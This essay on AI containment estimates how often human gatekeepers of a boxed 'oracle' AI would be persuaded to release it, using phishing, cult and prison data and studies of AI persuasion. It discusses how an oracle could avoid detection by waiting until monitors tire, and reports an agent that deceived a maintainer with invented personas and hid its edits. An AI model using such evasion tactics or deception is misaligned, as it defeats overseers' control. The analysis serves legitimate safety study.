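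Barker describes recruitment as a gradual process and rejects brainwashing as an explanation. The process resembles the way inmates lead officers from small favours to serious crimes. Amy never had to accept the whole plan at once. A gatekeeper's expertise might help him find a false step in a proof, but it would help him much less in noticing that his loyalties had shifted over the past year.

### The rate for someone who keeps coming back

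Fewer than 0.5% of all visitors to Moonie centres became lasting members. Among Galanter's guests who continued after the first weekend, about 31% joined. Because a gatekeeper has to keep coming back, the higher figure might seem more relevant to him.

But the guests who continued already felt closer to the group and accepted more of its beliefs than those who left. Gatekeepers would not select themselves this way, because the unimpressed ones would have to return too. If all of Galanter's guests had been obliged to stay for the full 21 days, the share who joined would have been 9% if none of the early dropouts had changed their minds, and 31% if they had joined as readily as those who chose to stay. It would probably have been closer to 9%, since the early dropouts liked the group less, but even that would be alarming among people guarding a dangerous AI.

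A gatekeeper should resist persuasion better than these guests. They had volunteered to attend, and the recruiters hardly left them alone. He would have training, colleagues and a home to go to. But he would face the oracle for far longer than three weeks, and some conversions are slow. Lofland and Stark describe a woman who resisted the group's pressure to move into its shared house for about 11 months. Within two months of moving in, she went from lukewarm belief to total dedication, and she later returned to Germany as a missionary. Anyone who had tested her resistance during those 11 months would probably have thought she was safe from conversion.

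## What repeated exposure does to a fixed panel

A panel of gatekeepers, like Lofland and Stark's late convert, has to withstand every attempt at persuasion, because an oracle may need only one to succeed. The speed at which the risk grows depends on how likely each attempt is to work and whether the same people keep failing.

### If every attempt is independent

Call the per-attempt rate p. A gatekeeper then has a chance of 1 − p of withstanding one attempt. If the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one tells us nothing about the next, his chance of withstanding n of them is (1 − p)^n. The chance that he gives in at least once is

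1 − (1 − p)^n

A panel of k gatekeepers who each face n attempts has kn opportunities to fail. The chance that at least one member gives in is

1 − (1 − p)^(kn)

Suppose a manipulative answer persuades a gatekeeper once in 1,000 times. A gatekeeper who reads 1,000 of these answers has a 63% chance of giving in at least once. If a panel of five gatekeepers each read every answer, the chance that at least one gives in passes 50% at the 139th answer and reaches 99% by the 1,000th.

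Kaplan-Moss made the same kind of calculation using an earlier edition of Verizon's annual data breach report, in which about 12% of recipients had clicked on a phishing message. He found that an attacker who sends about 35 emails has a 99% chance of success. That is right if the emails go to 35 different people, but if they all go to one person, it is right only if that person's own click rate is 12%, which we can't infer from the average.

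If 99 candidates in 100 would never give in to an oracle, and the hundredth gives in to 10% of its attempts, the average rate is still 0.1%. But a fixed panel of five people chosen at random has only a 5% chance of including anyone who can fail at all. The same average rate can therefore mean a 99% or a 5% chance of compromise, depending on how the failures are spread among people.

### Do the same people keep failing?

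The hospital phishing experiment is a good test because Ho and colleagues counted how many times each person failed. Their figures for the ten messages add up to roughly 18,800 failures in 147,900 messages sent, or 12.7%. Some staff missed a month or more, so this comes to 0.95 failures per person over eight months, or 11.9% per monthly test.

In the first month, 9.7% of the staff failed. By the eighth, 56% had failed at least once. If everyone had had the same 11.9% chance of failing each month, the figure would have been 64%. Some messages were much more convincing than others, but that doesn't explain the shortfall, since allowing for it raises the prediction slightly, to about 65%.

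| Tests failed in eight months | If everyone had the same rate | What happened | If each person had their own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| At least two | 24% | 25.9% | 25% |
| At least three | 6% | 9.8% | 10% |
| At least four | 1% | 3.5% | 3% |

Fewer people failed at least once than would be expected if failures were independent, but more failed three or four times. One person failed every test. If everyone had had the same failure rate, the chance of anyone among the hospital's 19,789 staff doing so would have been less than one in 1,000.

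Lain and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern. Their participants clicked on 5.67% of the messages. If everyone had been equally likely to click, 37% would have clicked at least once in eight messages and about 7% at least twice. The actual figures were 32.1% and 9.8%. The experiment itself produced some of this clustering, because only two thirds of the participants saw warnings. Allowing for the warnings lowers the first prediction from 37% to about 35%, so differences between people probably account for most of the gap.

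### Giving each person their own rate

The last column of the table comes from a beta-binomial model. It assumes that each person has their own constant rate and that these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 that depends on two numbers, a and b. The average rate is a/(a + b). For a given average, smaller values of a and b mean that people differ more from one another.

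The values a = 1.75 and b = 13 reproduce the hospital's average of 11.9% and its 44% share of staff who never failed in eight tests. Only those two figures were used to choose a and b, but the model also came close to the numbers of people who failed two, three and four times, so it seems to describe the staff fairly well.

Marketing researchers use the same idea to predict how long subscribers will stay. Fader and Hardie (2014), in *A Spreadsheet-Literate Non-Statistician's Guide to the Beta-Geometric Model*, explain how to do the calculation one step at a time. Of the people who have never failed, the share who also pass test number t is

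(b + t − 1)/(a + b + t − 1)

For the hospital, this gives 13/14.75 (88.1%) on the first test, 14/15.75 (88.9%) on the second, and 92.0% by the eighth. The product of all eight shares is 44%.

The pass rate rises although nobody in the model learns anything. The people who are easiest to fool fail early, and those who remain were harder to fool from the start. Fader and Hardie describe the same effect among 1,000 subscribers. In the first year 63% renewed, and in the fourth year 85% of the remaining customers did. The model reproduces these figures with customers whose loyalty never changes, so the rise does not show that customers grew more loyal.

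Clustering slows the growth of risk from repeated messages but doesn't stop it. If the hospital had kept sending messages, the model predicts that 6.6% of its staff would still never have failed after 50, compared with 0.2% if everyone had the same failure rate. A single staff member who received Kaplan-Moss's 35 emails would have about an 89% chance of failing at least once, compared with 99% under a uniform rate.

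Predicting 50 messages from eight is a long extrapolation. The subscription model has done well at such extrapolations. When fitted to four renewals, it predicted that 160 of the 1,000 customers would remain at the start of the thirteenth year, and 173 did. But Fader, Hardie and colleagues (2018), in *"How to Project Customer Retention" Revisited*, found that it worked badly for another group of customers when fitted to the same number of years.

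A different model can give a very different forecast. Suppose that about a quarter of the hospital's staff never click and each of the rest clicks on 16% of messages. This also leaves 44% who never fail in eight tests, but the quarter who never click still wouldn't have failed after 50 messages, or 5,000. The model fits the repeat failures less well, since it predicts that 2% of staff would fail four or more times and 3.5% did. Eight months of data can't rule out a smaller group who would never fail, which is the group a project would want to find.

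Some of these people may not read their email. At a university that ran a similar programme, staff opened only 35% of the messages in the campaigns that tracked opening. Someone who doesn't open a message can't fall for it, but a gatekeeper has to read every answer. Gatekeepers might therefore differ from each other less than office workers do, which would bring their risk closer to what the independence formula predicts.

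### Habit or character?

The university figures come from *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026), a study of 19,341 staff over 17 simulated phishing campaigns between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one message clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not.

The gap may arise because clicking makes people more likely to click again, or only because it reveals who was likely to click all along. In the hospital model, the second reason alone produces a gap. People who have just failed a test would fail the next one 17.5% of the time, compared with 11.1% for people who have just passed.

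Hydari and colleagues tried to separate the effect of clicking itself from stable differences between people. After they adjusted for differences between messages, the gap was 11.6 percentage points. After they also adjusted for each person's history and stable characteristics, they estimated that clicking itself might have caused between 1.4 and 7.1 of those points. They conclude that most repeat clicking reflects who people are, which is reasonable but not secure. On the low estimate, stable differences explain almost 90% of the gap. But they prefer the estimate of 7.1, which they also call a plausible upper limit, and on that estimate their adjustments explain only about 40%.

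If clicking does make people more likely to click again, the tests may be part of the cause. Staff who clicked saw a friendly lesson and suffered no harm, which may have taught them that clicking was safe. The effect was slightly larger for people who spent at least 20 seconds on the lesson than for those who left it almost at once. It nearly vanished when the lesson explained both how the message had exploited the reader's emotions or mental shortcuts and how to report it. The university didn't assign these lessons at random, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a project that tests its gatekeepers with harmless false answers should make sure they don't learn that failing is safe.

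### What screening can achieve

If differences in people's susceptibility last, a project can test candidates before hiring them. A list of people who fail repeatedly is useful for this even if it is weak evidence about whether training works. The hospital model gives a rough idea of how much such a test could achieve.

| Tests passed in a row | Share of candidates who pass them all | Average failure rate of those who pass | Chance that one of them fails at least once in the next 50 |
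|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11.9% | 93% |
| 8 | 44% | 7.7% | 88% |
| 20 | 20% | 5.0% | 80% |
| 50 | 7% | 2.7% | 64% |

Screening candidates with 50 tests would cut the average failure rate by more than three quarters, far more than training did in any of the controlled workplace trials. But the project would have to turn away 93% of its candidates. Each person who passed would still have a 64% chance of failing at least once in the next 50 tests, so a panel of five would almost certainly include someone who did.

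These candidates would have passed only tests at the level of a phishing email. An oracle could use arguments that no tester had thought of, and people who are hard to fool in one way may not be hard to fool in another. In the university results, the effect of a past click on the next one was 4.1 points when the two messages shared no tactics (such as urgency or an appeal to authority) and 11.1 points when they used the same ones. People seem to have particular weaknesses as well as a general one, so a screening test can miss the weaknesses it doesn't cover.

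Screening also makes it risky to replace gatekeepers. A project might want to rotate its staff so that nobody spends years with the oracle. But newcomers who haven't passed the same tests would fail 11.9% of the time on average, compared with 2.7% for the current panel members. Rotation makes sense only if long exposure increases a gatekeeper's failure rate more than replacing them with someone the project knows less well.

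### How many gatekeepers have to give in

The analysis so far assumes that one compromised gatekeeper is enough to release the oracle. If several people had to agree, the risk would depend on whether they tend to give in together. To see how much this matters, suppose each of five gatekeepers has a 56% chance of giving in at some point, the figure for the hospital's staff over eight months. Real gatekeepers would presumably do better, but a high figure makes the differences easier to see.

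| Rule for release | If the five judge independently | If one argument persuades all of them or none |
|---|---|---|
| Any one gatekeeper is enough | 98% | 56% |
| Three of the five must agree | 61% | 56% |
| All five must agree | 6% | 56% |

Gatekeepers who think alike make a panel of five safer if any one of them can release the oracle, because the oracle doesn't get five separate chances to persuade someone. But if all five must agree to the release, thinking alike removes nearly all the benefit of having five. A project that requires unanimity should therefore choose people who differ in training and temperament, although those differences would increase the danger from anything one gatekeeper can do alone, such as passing on a file.

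Majority voting makes things worse in this example because each gatekeeper is more likely than not to give in. If each had a 10% chance of giving in and they judged independently, the chance of a majority giving in would be less than 1%.

The 6% also assumes that a gatekeeper who gives in stays persuaded while the oracle tries to persuade the others. That might be true of a religious convert, but not of someone who clicks on a link. If each gatekeeper had an 11.9% chance of falling for a message, and all five had to fall for the same one in the same month, the chance would be about one in 42,000. After thinking about it for a while, SoundLogic regretted releasing the AI, so requiring every gatekeeper to confirm the decision a month later might help against temporary persuasion.

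Panel members are unlikely to fail completely independently, because a very good message raises everyone's chance of failing at once. Suppose five hospital employees had all received the same message, picked at random from the ten. If every message had the average failure rate, all five would have failed about once in 31,000 tries. The actual rates ranged from under 2% to over 30%, so all five would have failed about once in 2,200 tries. An attacker who always sent the vacation message would have fooled all five about once in 360 tries. These figures assume the five don't talk to each other, so any influence they had on one another would be an additional effect.

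### When a failed attempt can be the last

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that the manipulator can keep trying. An oracle may not be able to, because a gatekeeper who recognises an attempt can report it, and the project can then shut the oracle down.

Suppose each attempt has a chance p of succeeding and a chance d of detection, which ends the series. Otherwise nothing happens and the oracle tries again. It can succeed on the first attempt, with chance p, or on the second after one attempt without a result, with chance (1 − p − d)p, and so on. These chances add up to

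p/(p + d)

Without detection, even a tiny probability p of success per attempt makes compromise almost certain if the attempts go on long enough. But if p is 0.1% and each attempt also has a probability d of 1% of being detected and ending the attempts, the chance that the oracle ever succeeds is only 9%, however many attempts it is allowed.

Phishing data give a rough idea of the ratio of failures to reports among ordinary staff. At the company Lain and colleagues studied, participants did something dangerous in response to 4.1% of the messages and reported 9.4%. If a report had ended the series, the attacker would have succeeded first 31% of the time against a single reader. At the university, people clicked on 12.5% of the messages and reported only 5.6%, so the attacker would have succeeded first 69% of the time. At the company, 6% of those who did something dangerous and saw no lesson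 explaining it reported the message immediately afterwards. That could be too late if they had just released an oracle.

Enlarging the panel barely changes the attacker's chance of causing a compromise before anyone reports the attack, because with more readers both the first compromise and the first report come sooner. If five of the company's employees read each message independently and any one of them could cause a compromise, the attacker would still win between 25% and 37% of the time, depending on whether a report in the same round came early enough to help.

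A panel helps much more if it takes all five to release the oracle but only one to stop it. If the members judged independently at the company's rates, the chance that all five would give in to one message before anybody reported anything would be about one in three million. That figure is far too low, because an argument strong enough to convince four people would probably convince the fifth. If one manipulative answer in 1,000 could win over the whole panel, the chance would be about one in 400, and almost all of that risk would come from arguments that work on everyone.

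Choosing people who report is one of the more promising things a project could do. At the university, reporting clustered much more strongly than clicking. People who had reported one message reported the next 42.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for everyone else. At those rates, five independent readers who had reported before would have a 94% chance of producing at least one report, compared with 19% for five who had not.

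But an oracle's failed attempts may be harder to notice than a phishing email. A false premise in a long answer can fail to convince a gatekeeper without making him suspicious, which leaves the oracle no worse off. If d were 0.01% instead of 1%, with p still at 0.1%, the oracle would succeed 91% of the time. It could also reduce the risk of detection by choosing weaker arguments that are less likely to alarm the gatekeeper.

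Raising d also causes more false alarms. If each gatekeeper wrongly reports one honest answer in 1,000, a panel of five that reads 1,000 honest answers will needlessly stop the project about five times.

### Which rate, and per what?

The record of prison officers suggests that long-term confinement is much less risky than phishing rates make it look. In England and Wales, penalties and convictions together come to just under 0.2% of officers a year. At 0.2% a year, five gatekeepers serving for ten years (50 years of service in total) would have about a 10% chance of at least one compromise. If the same few officers account for nearly all of the risk every year, the chance could be as low as 1%, because a panel of five would probably not include one of them.

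The assumptions about what the prison figures leave out matter more than the formula. Every row of this table except the last starts from the same 0.2%.

| Assumption about the rate | Rate for each gatekeeper | Chance of at least one compromise among five in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeepers are like the average officer | 0.2% a year | 10% |
| The prison service finds only one case in five | 1% a year | 39% |
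| Skilled inmates seriously target only one officer in 50 | 10% a year | More than 99% |
| Gatekeepers are like office staff who receive a phishing test each month | 1.4% a message | More than 99% |

The 1.4% is the median click rate for simulated phishing emails in Verizon's 2026 report, according to Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. The median was 2% for simulations that used voice calls or text messages. At 1.4%, someone who received eight emails would have an 11% chance of clicking at least once, whereas 56% of the hospital's staff did so. An attacker would need about 330 emails for a 99% chance of success, not 35. Even among click rates for simulated or real phishing, the figures differ by a factor of nine. A median also doesn't show which organisations have high rates, and the companies in such a dataset may send easier tests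 than the hospital did.

The unit of a failure rate matters as much as the reference class. A gatekeeper who reads 1,000 manipulative answers a year, with a 0.1% chance of giving in to each, has a 63% chance of giving in within the year. A rate of 0.1% per answer is therefore far worse than 0.2% per year, though it sounds lower. If five gatekeepers each read that many answers, keeping the risk that any of them gives in below 10% over ten years would require a rate of about one in 475,000 per answer. No test could realistically confirm this, because being 95% sure would take about 1.4 million attempts without a failure.

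An answer may not be the right unit for counting attempts, though. An oracle that is honest 999 times out of 1,000 makes only one attempt. If it spends two years winning a gatekeeper's trust before asking for anything, as a patient inmate might, those two years may be better treated as a single attempt with a high chance of success. Counting each friendly answer as a failed attempt to corrupt the gatekeeper would make him look far safer than he is. The yearly prison rate avoids this problem because it counts the outcome of whatever inmates did during the year. It is probably the better starting point for slow manipulation, while a rate per answer makes more sense for errors that slip past a reader.

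### When the rates change

Both p and d are likely to change over several years. If p differs between attempts, the chance of withstanding them all is the product of the chances of withstanding each one. When the values of p are small, this product depends almost entirely on their sum.

Suppose an oracle learns about its readers, and its chance of compromising each of them rises in steps from 0.01% per answer to 0.1% over 1,000 answers. A panel of five would have a 94% chance of at least one compromise, compared with 39% if the rate had stayed at 0.01%. Anyone who measured the rate only during the first 100 answers would badly underestimate the danger.

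Gatekeepers can learn too. If the rate started at 0.1% but halved after every 100 answers, the panel's risk would level off at about 63%, however many answers the oracle gave. Repeated exposure makes failure inevitable only if the rates fall too slowly. Tóth and colleagues cite research by De Bona and Paci in which urgency and authority had become less effective in phishing messages, probably because people had grown used to them. Such familiarity helps gatekeepers resist old tricks, but it also gives the manipulator a reason to change tactics.

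Tiredness may weaken a panel's ability to notice persuasion attempts more than its ability to resist them. If a bored panel's chance of noticing an attempt fell from 1% to 0.1%, while p, the chance that an attempt persuades, stayed at 0.1%, the oracle's chance of succeeding before it was noticed would rise from 9% to 50%. Lain and colleagues saw no decline in reporting over 15 months, which is encouraging, but their participants received a simulated message only every couple of months. The guards at Clinton had to check the same beds every night, and they stopped looking. An oracle that could tell when its readers had stopped looking would do best to behave perfectly until then.

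A project might not notice that its gatekeepers were becoming easier to persuade. Fader and colleagues extended the subscription model so that each customer's chance of leaving could rise or fall over time. When a customer's chance of leaving changed, it was more likely to rise, even though the share of remaining customers who renewed went up every year. The least loyal customers had left, which hid the change in the others. Similarly, a panel that dismissed everyone who failed a test could report fewer failures each year while every remaining member grew more willing to believe the oracle.

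## How AI systems compare with human social engineers so far

The case against relying on gatekeepers depends on the assumption that an AI would manipulate people at least as well as other humans do. Nobody can test this on a superhuman machine, but researchers have compared existing language models with human manipulators, and the results depend on the task. In a phishing experiment on more than 7,000 people, humans who tailored their emails did far better than the AI. In text conversations, recent models have outperformed even expert humans.

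### Phishing emails

Spear phishing means writing a phishing message for a particular recipient. It used to take a person time and skill, but a language model can now research the target and write the email.

In an early test described in Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, researchers sent phishing emails to 112 people. When GPT-4 had written the email, 37% clicked, compared with 74% when humans had written it using a method that stresses credibility and relevance to the reader.

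A year later, AI seemed to have caught up with human experts. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people around universities, who thought they had signed up for targeted marketing emails, and randomly divided them into four groups. In the group sent an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for emails from human experts, 54% for emails from a fully automated AI system, and 56% for emails from the AI with some human help.

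The tie doesn't show that the AI wrote as well as the experts, because the AI looked up each person on the web and wrote each of them a separate email, while the experts sent their whole group one email about a research collaboration. Each group also had only about 25 people, so the AI's true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test on 7,741 people at a university. Their system searched the web for each person's email address, and language models turned the results into a profile and then an email. Of the people sent these emails, 10.0% clicked, compared with 3.9% for generic phishing. It made no difference whether a human or a model had written the generic version. When humans researched the recipients and wrote the personalised emails, 24.2% clicked.

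The humans did more than twice as well as the AI, but the AI setup was fairly weak. The researchers used only models they could run on their own computers, gave the models the first five search results for each person, and made little effort to optimise them. The researchers regard 10.0% as a conservative estimate of what an attacker could achieve.

Each AI email cost about three cents. That low cost greatly helps criminals, who can send thousands of emails and profit even if few succeed. It would help an oracle with five readers very little, because its success would depend more on the quality of its messages than on their number.

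When emails aren't tailored to individuals, AI and human writers seem to do about equally well. In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models*, Bethany and colleagues (2024) compared the two on roughly 9,000 employees of another university and described the results as strikingly similar. The humans' advantage with personalised emails may therefore have come from choosing better details rather than from better writing.

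*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this explanation. In the study, 180 American workers rated AI-written emails that they knew to be simulated phishing. The least personal emails mentioned only the person's workplace. Successive versions added a name and job title, then the person's duties, and finally a colleague and a shared project. Each addition raised the odds that someone would say they'd click by 28%, so the most personal emails had about twice the odds of the least personal. Wrong or vague details made people suspicious. A web search will produce some wrong details, but an oracle that had answered a gatekeeper's questions for months would know his work very well.

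### Phone calls and a week of messages

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes a system that makes scam phone calls using a language model and a synthetic voice. In the experiment, 240 people played a secretary at an invented company. Each took three calls from the system without knowing that the caller was an AI. Two calls were harmless, and in the other the system tried to get the chief executive's direct number or the secretary's password or Social Security number. Of the 240 people, 124 (52%) gave away the information.

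Warnings cut the success rate far more than the phishing lessons at the hospital did. Among people told only to behave professionally, 46 of 60 (77%) disclosed the secret. In the most heavily warned group, who were told which details were sensitive and that criminals had already attacked the company by phone, 20 of 60 (33%) did.

But a third of these people gave in within minutes of a specific warning. The secrets were fictional, so they had nothing to lose, which may have made them careless. One participant who gave out the number wrote that their real employer, an IT company, would never do so. The researchers also ran the four levels of warning one after another instead of assigning people to them at random. No human made any of the calls, so the experiment can't show whether the AI was better or worse than a human caller.

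Of the 116 people who kept the secret, 48 never directly refused. They offered to transfer the call to a colleague or asked the caller to send an email. A gatekeeper might also find it easier to hold out if he could always refer a request to someone else.

Romance scams are a better test of slow manipulation. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) told 22 people that they were taking part in a study of online relationships. For seven days each participant texted two partners, one a trained human and the other an AI posing as human. The partners followed similar plans based on scammers' manuals, but kept the conversations platonic. On the last day each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people) and the humans persuaded 18% (about four).

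This is the only one of these experiments in which an AI built up trust for days before asking for anything, but it was small. If the AI and the humans were equally persuasive, a gap this large would still arise by chance between 3% and 18% of the time, depending on how many people installed both apps. The AI's app was also a productivity tool, while the humans' was a puzzle game, and some people may have preferred the tool. Another ten people dropped out, and counting them all as failures for the AI would lower its success rate to 31%.

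The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, not professional criminals. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, many of them victims of trafficking. All 34 they asked about AI said workers used ChatGPT every day, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages. But the gangs still gave the last stage, when the victim hands over money, to their most skilled human operators. Criminals have a strong incentive to use whatever works best, so this suggests they didn't yet trust AI with that stage. Forced labour was cheaper than paying for a model, which may explain why they had automated so little of the earlier stages.

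### Debate champions and fundraisers

Hackenburg and colleagues provide much stronger evidence that AI can beat skilled humans at persuasion, although mostly at changing opinions. Their paper, now titled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the three experiments on politics, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a human or an AI, without being told which. The table compares the results with those of a chat unrelated to politics.

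| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Points by which the AI did better |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. 43 of them were also coached for eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. None of the 275 humans in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AI's average.

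People give up nothing when they change an opinion about policy, so the researchers also tested whether an AI could get them to donate money. They hired 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity Save the Children. After a text conversation with a canvasser or the AI, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

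This result should be applied to gatekeepers with some care, because giving a few pence to a well-known charity isn't against anyone's duty and is hardly against their interest. Much of the AI's lead also came from larger donations rather than more donors. It persuaded only six more people in every 100 to give anything. Releasing an oracle is a yes-or-no decision, so the smaller lead in the number of donors is probably the better guide.

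The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. A project could therefore make gatekeepers wait before acting on a decision, but nobody knows how long the wait would need to be, and an oracle that talked to them every day could renew the effect.

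### Skill, speed or volume?

The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote an average of 54 words in about a minute and a half. To test how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI systems write messages of about 55 words at the debaters' pace. Those systems lost their entire lead over the coached debaters.

This suggests that the AI's advantage came from writing more, not from choosing better what to write. Because the researchers limited speed and length together, the experiment can't separate their effects, but other evidence suggests that the amount written mattered more. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted version. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for almost 90% of the variation in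 how far opinions moved.

A slow, terse AI was as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world after weeks of preparation. This tie gives some support to people who doubt that superhuman persuasion is possible, since it is what one would expect if skill levelled off near the human maximum. But the researchers had told the AI to persuade by giving information, so the tie doesn't show how well it could have done with other strategies. Since the AI matched the debaters despite its short answers, limiting the length of an oracle's answers might remove an advantage over human manipulators but still leave it at least as persuasive as they are.

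The AI in the romance experiment couldn't gain an advantage by writing long messages, because its instructions called for 10 to 30 words. The system also added delays and typing mistakes to make it seem human. The AI may have succeeded by being attentive. Participants sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages, and one called it "a very good listener". A human with other duties can't easily be as attentive, though a professional scammer might come closer than a university employee.

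Of the findings about volume, the most worrying for a gatekeeper is that false claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as true ones. People who heard a larger share of false claims were also hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. These people were chatting for a modest payment and had little reason to check anything. A gatekeeper would be paid to check, but 37 claims made in a quarter of an hour would take him days if each needed a proper test. He would be safer if he could refuse to act on any claim he hadn't checked.

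### An AI agent and an open-source maintainer

In all these experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade or deceive someone. In July 2026 an AI agent tried to deceive a real gatekeeper without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well several models could solve a computer-security challenge. It had given them internet access and switched off some of their safety filters.

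AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer decides whether to accept it. The agent researched the maintainers and posed as several invented people to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

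The maintainer had a job similar to a gatekeeper's and had not been warned that the contributor was a deceptive AI. Human caution also helped when a member of the public, suspicious of the code, opened it only in an isolated environment where it could do no harm.

A single refusal is encouraging, but it would not be surprising even if such an attempt worked 90% of the time. The agent was also trying to solve a technical problem, and deception was only one of the methods it tried. A system that had trained on thousands of maintainers might do much better. AISI warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

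It is also unclear how much the incident reveals about the agent's willingness to deceive people. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the 122 runs of the challenge, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. AISI could not establish how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people and not a simulation.

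### Telling people that they face an AI

The maintainer and the participants in the phone and romance experiments didn't know they were dealing with a machine. A gatekeeper would know, which might weaken the machine's influence.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes a test of this idea on 1,601 Americans. Everyone read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. In the 2026 test on personal questions, it also made almost no difference whether people knew they faced an AI.

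Earlier studies were less consistent. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one study in which people liked vaccine messages less when the messages were labelled as coming from an AI, and another in which the same kind of label made people judge arguments less persuasive. People may say they distrust a machine's argument and still be persuaded by it, which would explain part of the disagreement. It wouldn't explain a study of legal advice, in which people were more willing to act on a model's advice than on a lawyer's, but only when they didn't know which was which. Even in that study, labelling the advice seems only to have removed the model's advantage.

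A label also gives people much less reason for caution than a gatekeeper would have, because it identifies the author without suggesting that the author might be hostile. The words "expert AI model" may even have encouraged trust. In the phone experiment, people who didn't know the caller was an AI became far more careful once they knew that callers might be criminals. A gatekeeper's best protection is therefore probably knowing that the oracle may be trying to manipulate him, rather than knowing that it is a machine. As with warnings about human fraudsters, that protection may fade without repeated reminders.

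### The missing experiment

No experiment has tested an AI more persuasive than any human against trained, forewarned gatekeepers over a period of months. Each existing experiment lacks several of these conditions.

| Experiment | Length of contact | Had anyone warned people about manipulation? | What they could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI phone calls | Up to ten minutes per call | Yes, in three of the four groups | Nothing |
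| Romance scam | Seven days | No | Nothing |
| Political conversations | Typically 14 minutes | No | Nothing |
| Charity donations | Typically ten minutes | No | Up to £1 |

Part of the gap would be fairly easy to fill. Researchers could train 120 people to refuse one specific request, promise each a large bonus for holding out, and tell them someone would try to change their minds over the next six months. Half would work with an AI every day, and half with a team of professional social engineers using the same text chat. Existing models would be good enough for a first attempt, because they already outperform expert humans in short text conversations.

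If the AI succeeded more often than the professionals, that would directly support the assumption that an AI manipulates people at least as well as humans do. If nobody gave in to either, gatekeepers would look much safer than the phishing figures suggest. But even if none of the 60 people who faced the AI gave in, the true failure rate could be as high as 5%. If five gatekeepers each had that failure rate over six months and failed independently, there would be a 23% chance of at least one failure. A more persuasive model might succeed more often.

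## How an answering system differs from a human manipulator

Until someone runs an experiment like that, any estimate for an oracle has to start from human manipulators and adjust for how an oracle differs from them. Some differences make the human rates too high for an oracle, and others make them too low. Few affect all the evidence equally. For example, phishing depends on a disguise, but Madoff cheated his clients under his own name.

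### What an oracle lacks

A gatekeeper knows that every answer comes from the oracle, but the hospital's staff didn't know who was writing to them, because all ten phishing messages used a false identity. The supposed senders listed by Ho and colleagues included the hospital's own IT and human resources departments, a doctor sharing a medical file and a traffic authority collecting a fine. The callers who posed as computer support or as a doctor also needed a false identity. In this respect, success rates from phishing and pretexting are too high to apply to a gatekeeper.

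Knowing who wrote an argument does much less to protect people from it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 94.6% of the participants who saw a label believed it, yet the label did not significantly change how accurate they thought the message was. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes a study in which people rated an adviser as less competent once they learned it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice. If people knew an oracle was an AI, it would have much more trouble getting a password from them, but hardly any more trouble convincing them of a false claim.

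The gatekeeper's knowledge that a text came from the oracle also protects only the people who share it. If he pastes a paragraph from the oracle into an email to an engineer, the engineer sees a message from a colleague. The oracle's text then comes from a trusted sender, which the oracle could not invent for itself, and the phishing studies become relevant again. A project could reduce this risk by labelling the oracle's text wherever it goes.

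An oracle that communicates by text has no face or voice, and it can't begin a physical relationship or hand over cash in advance. This matters most for the prison evidence, because the Ministry of Justice's disciplinary figures count inappropriate relationships, most of which would be hard for an oracle to imitate. It might still form a friendship, as the AI in the romance experiment did by text alone. It could also bribe a gatekeeper with information, such as a hint about which shares to buy, but anyone who read the conversation would see the bribe.

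Human manipulators often depend on nobody else seeing the conversation. A project can record everything the oracle and the gatekeeper write to each other, which would make blackmail much harder. An oracle can't threaten to expose a gatekeeper's small breach of the rules if the gatekeeper's supervisor has already read about it.

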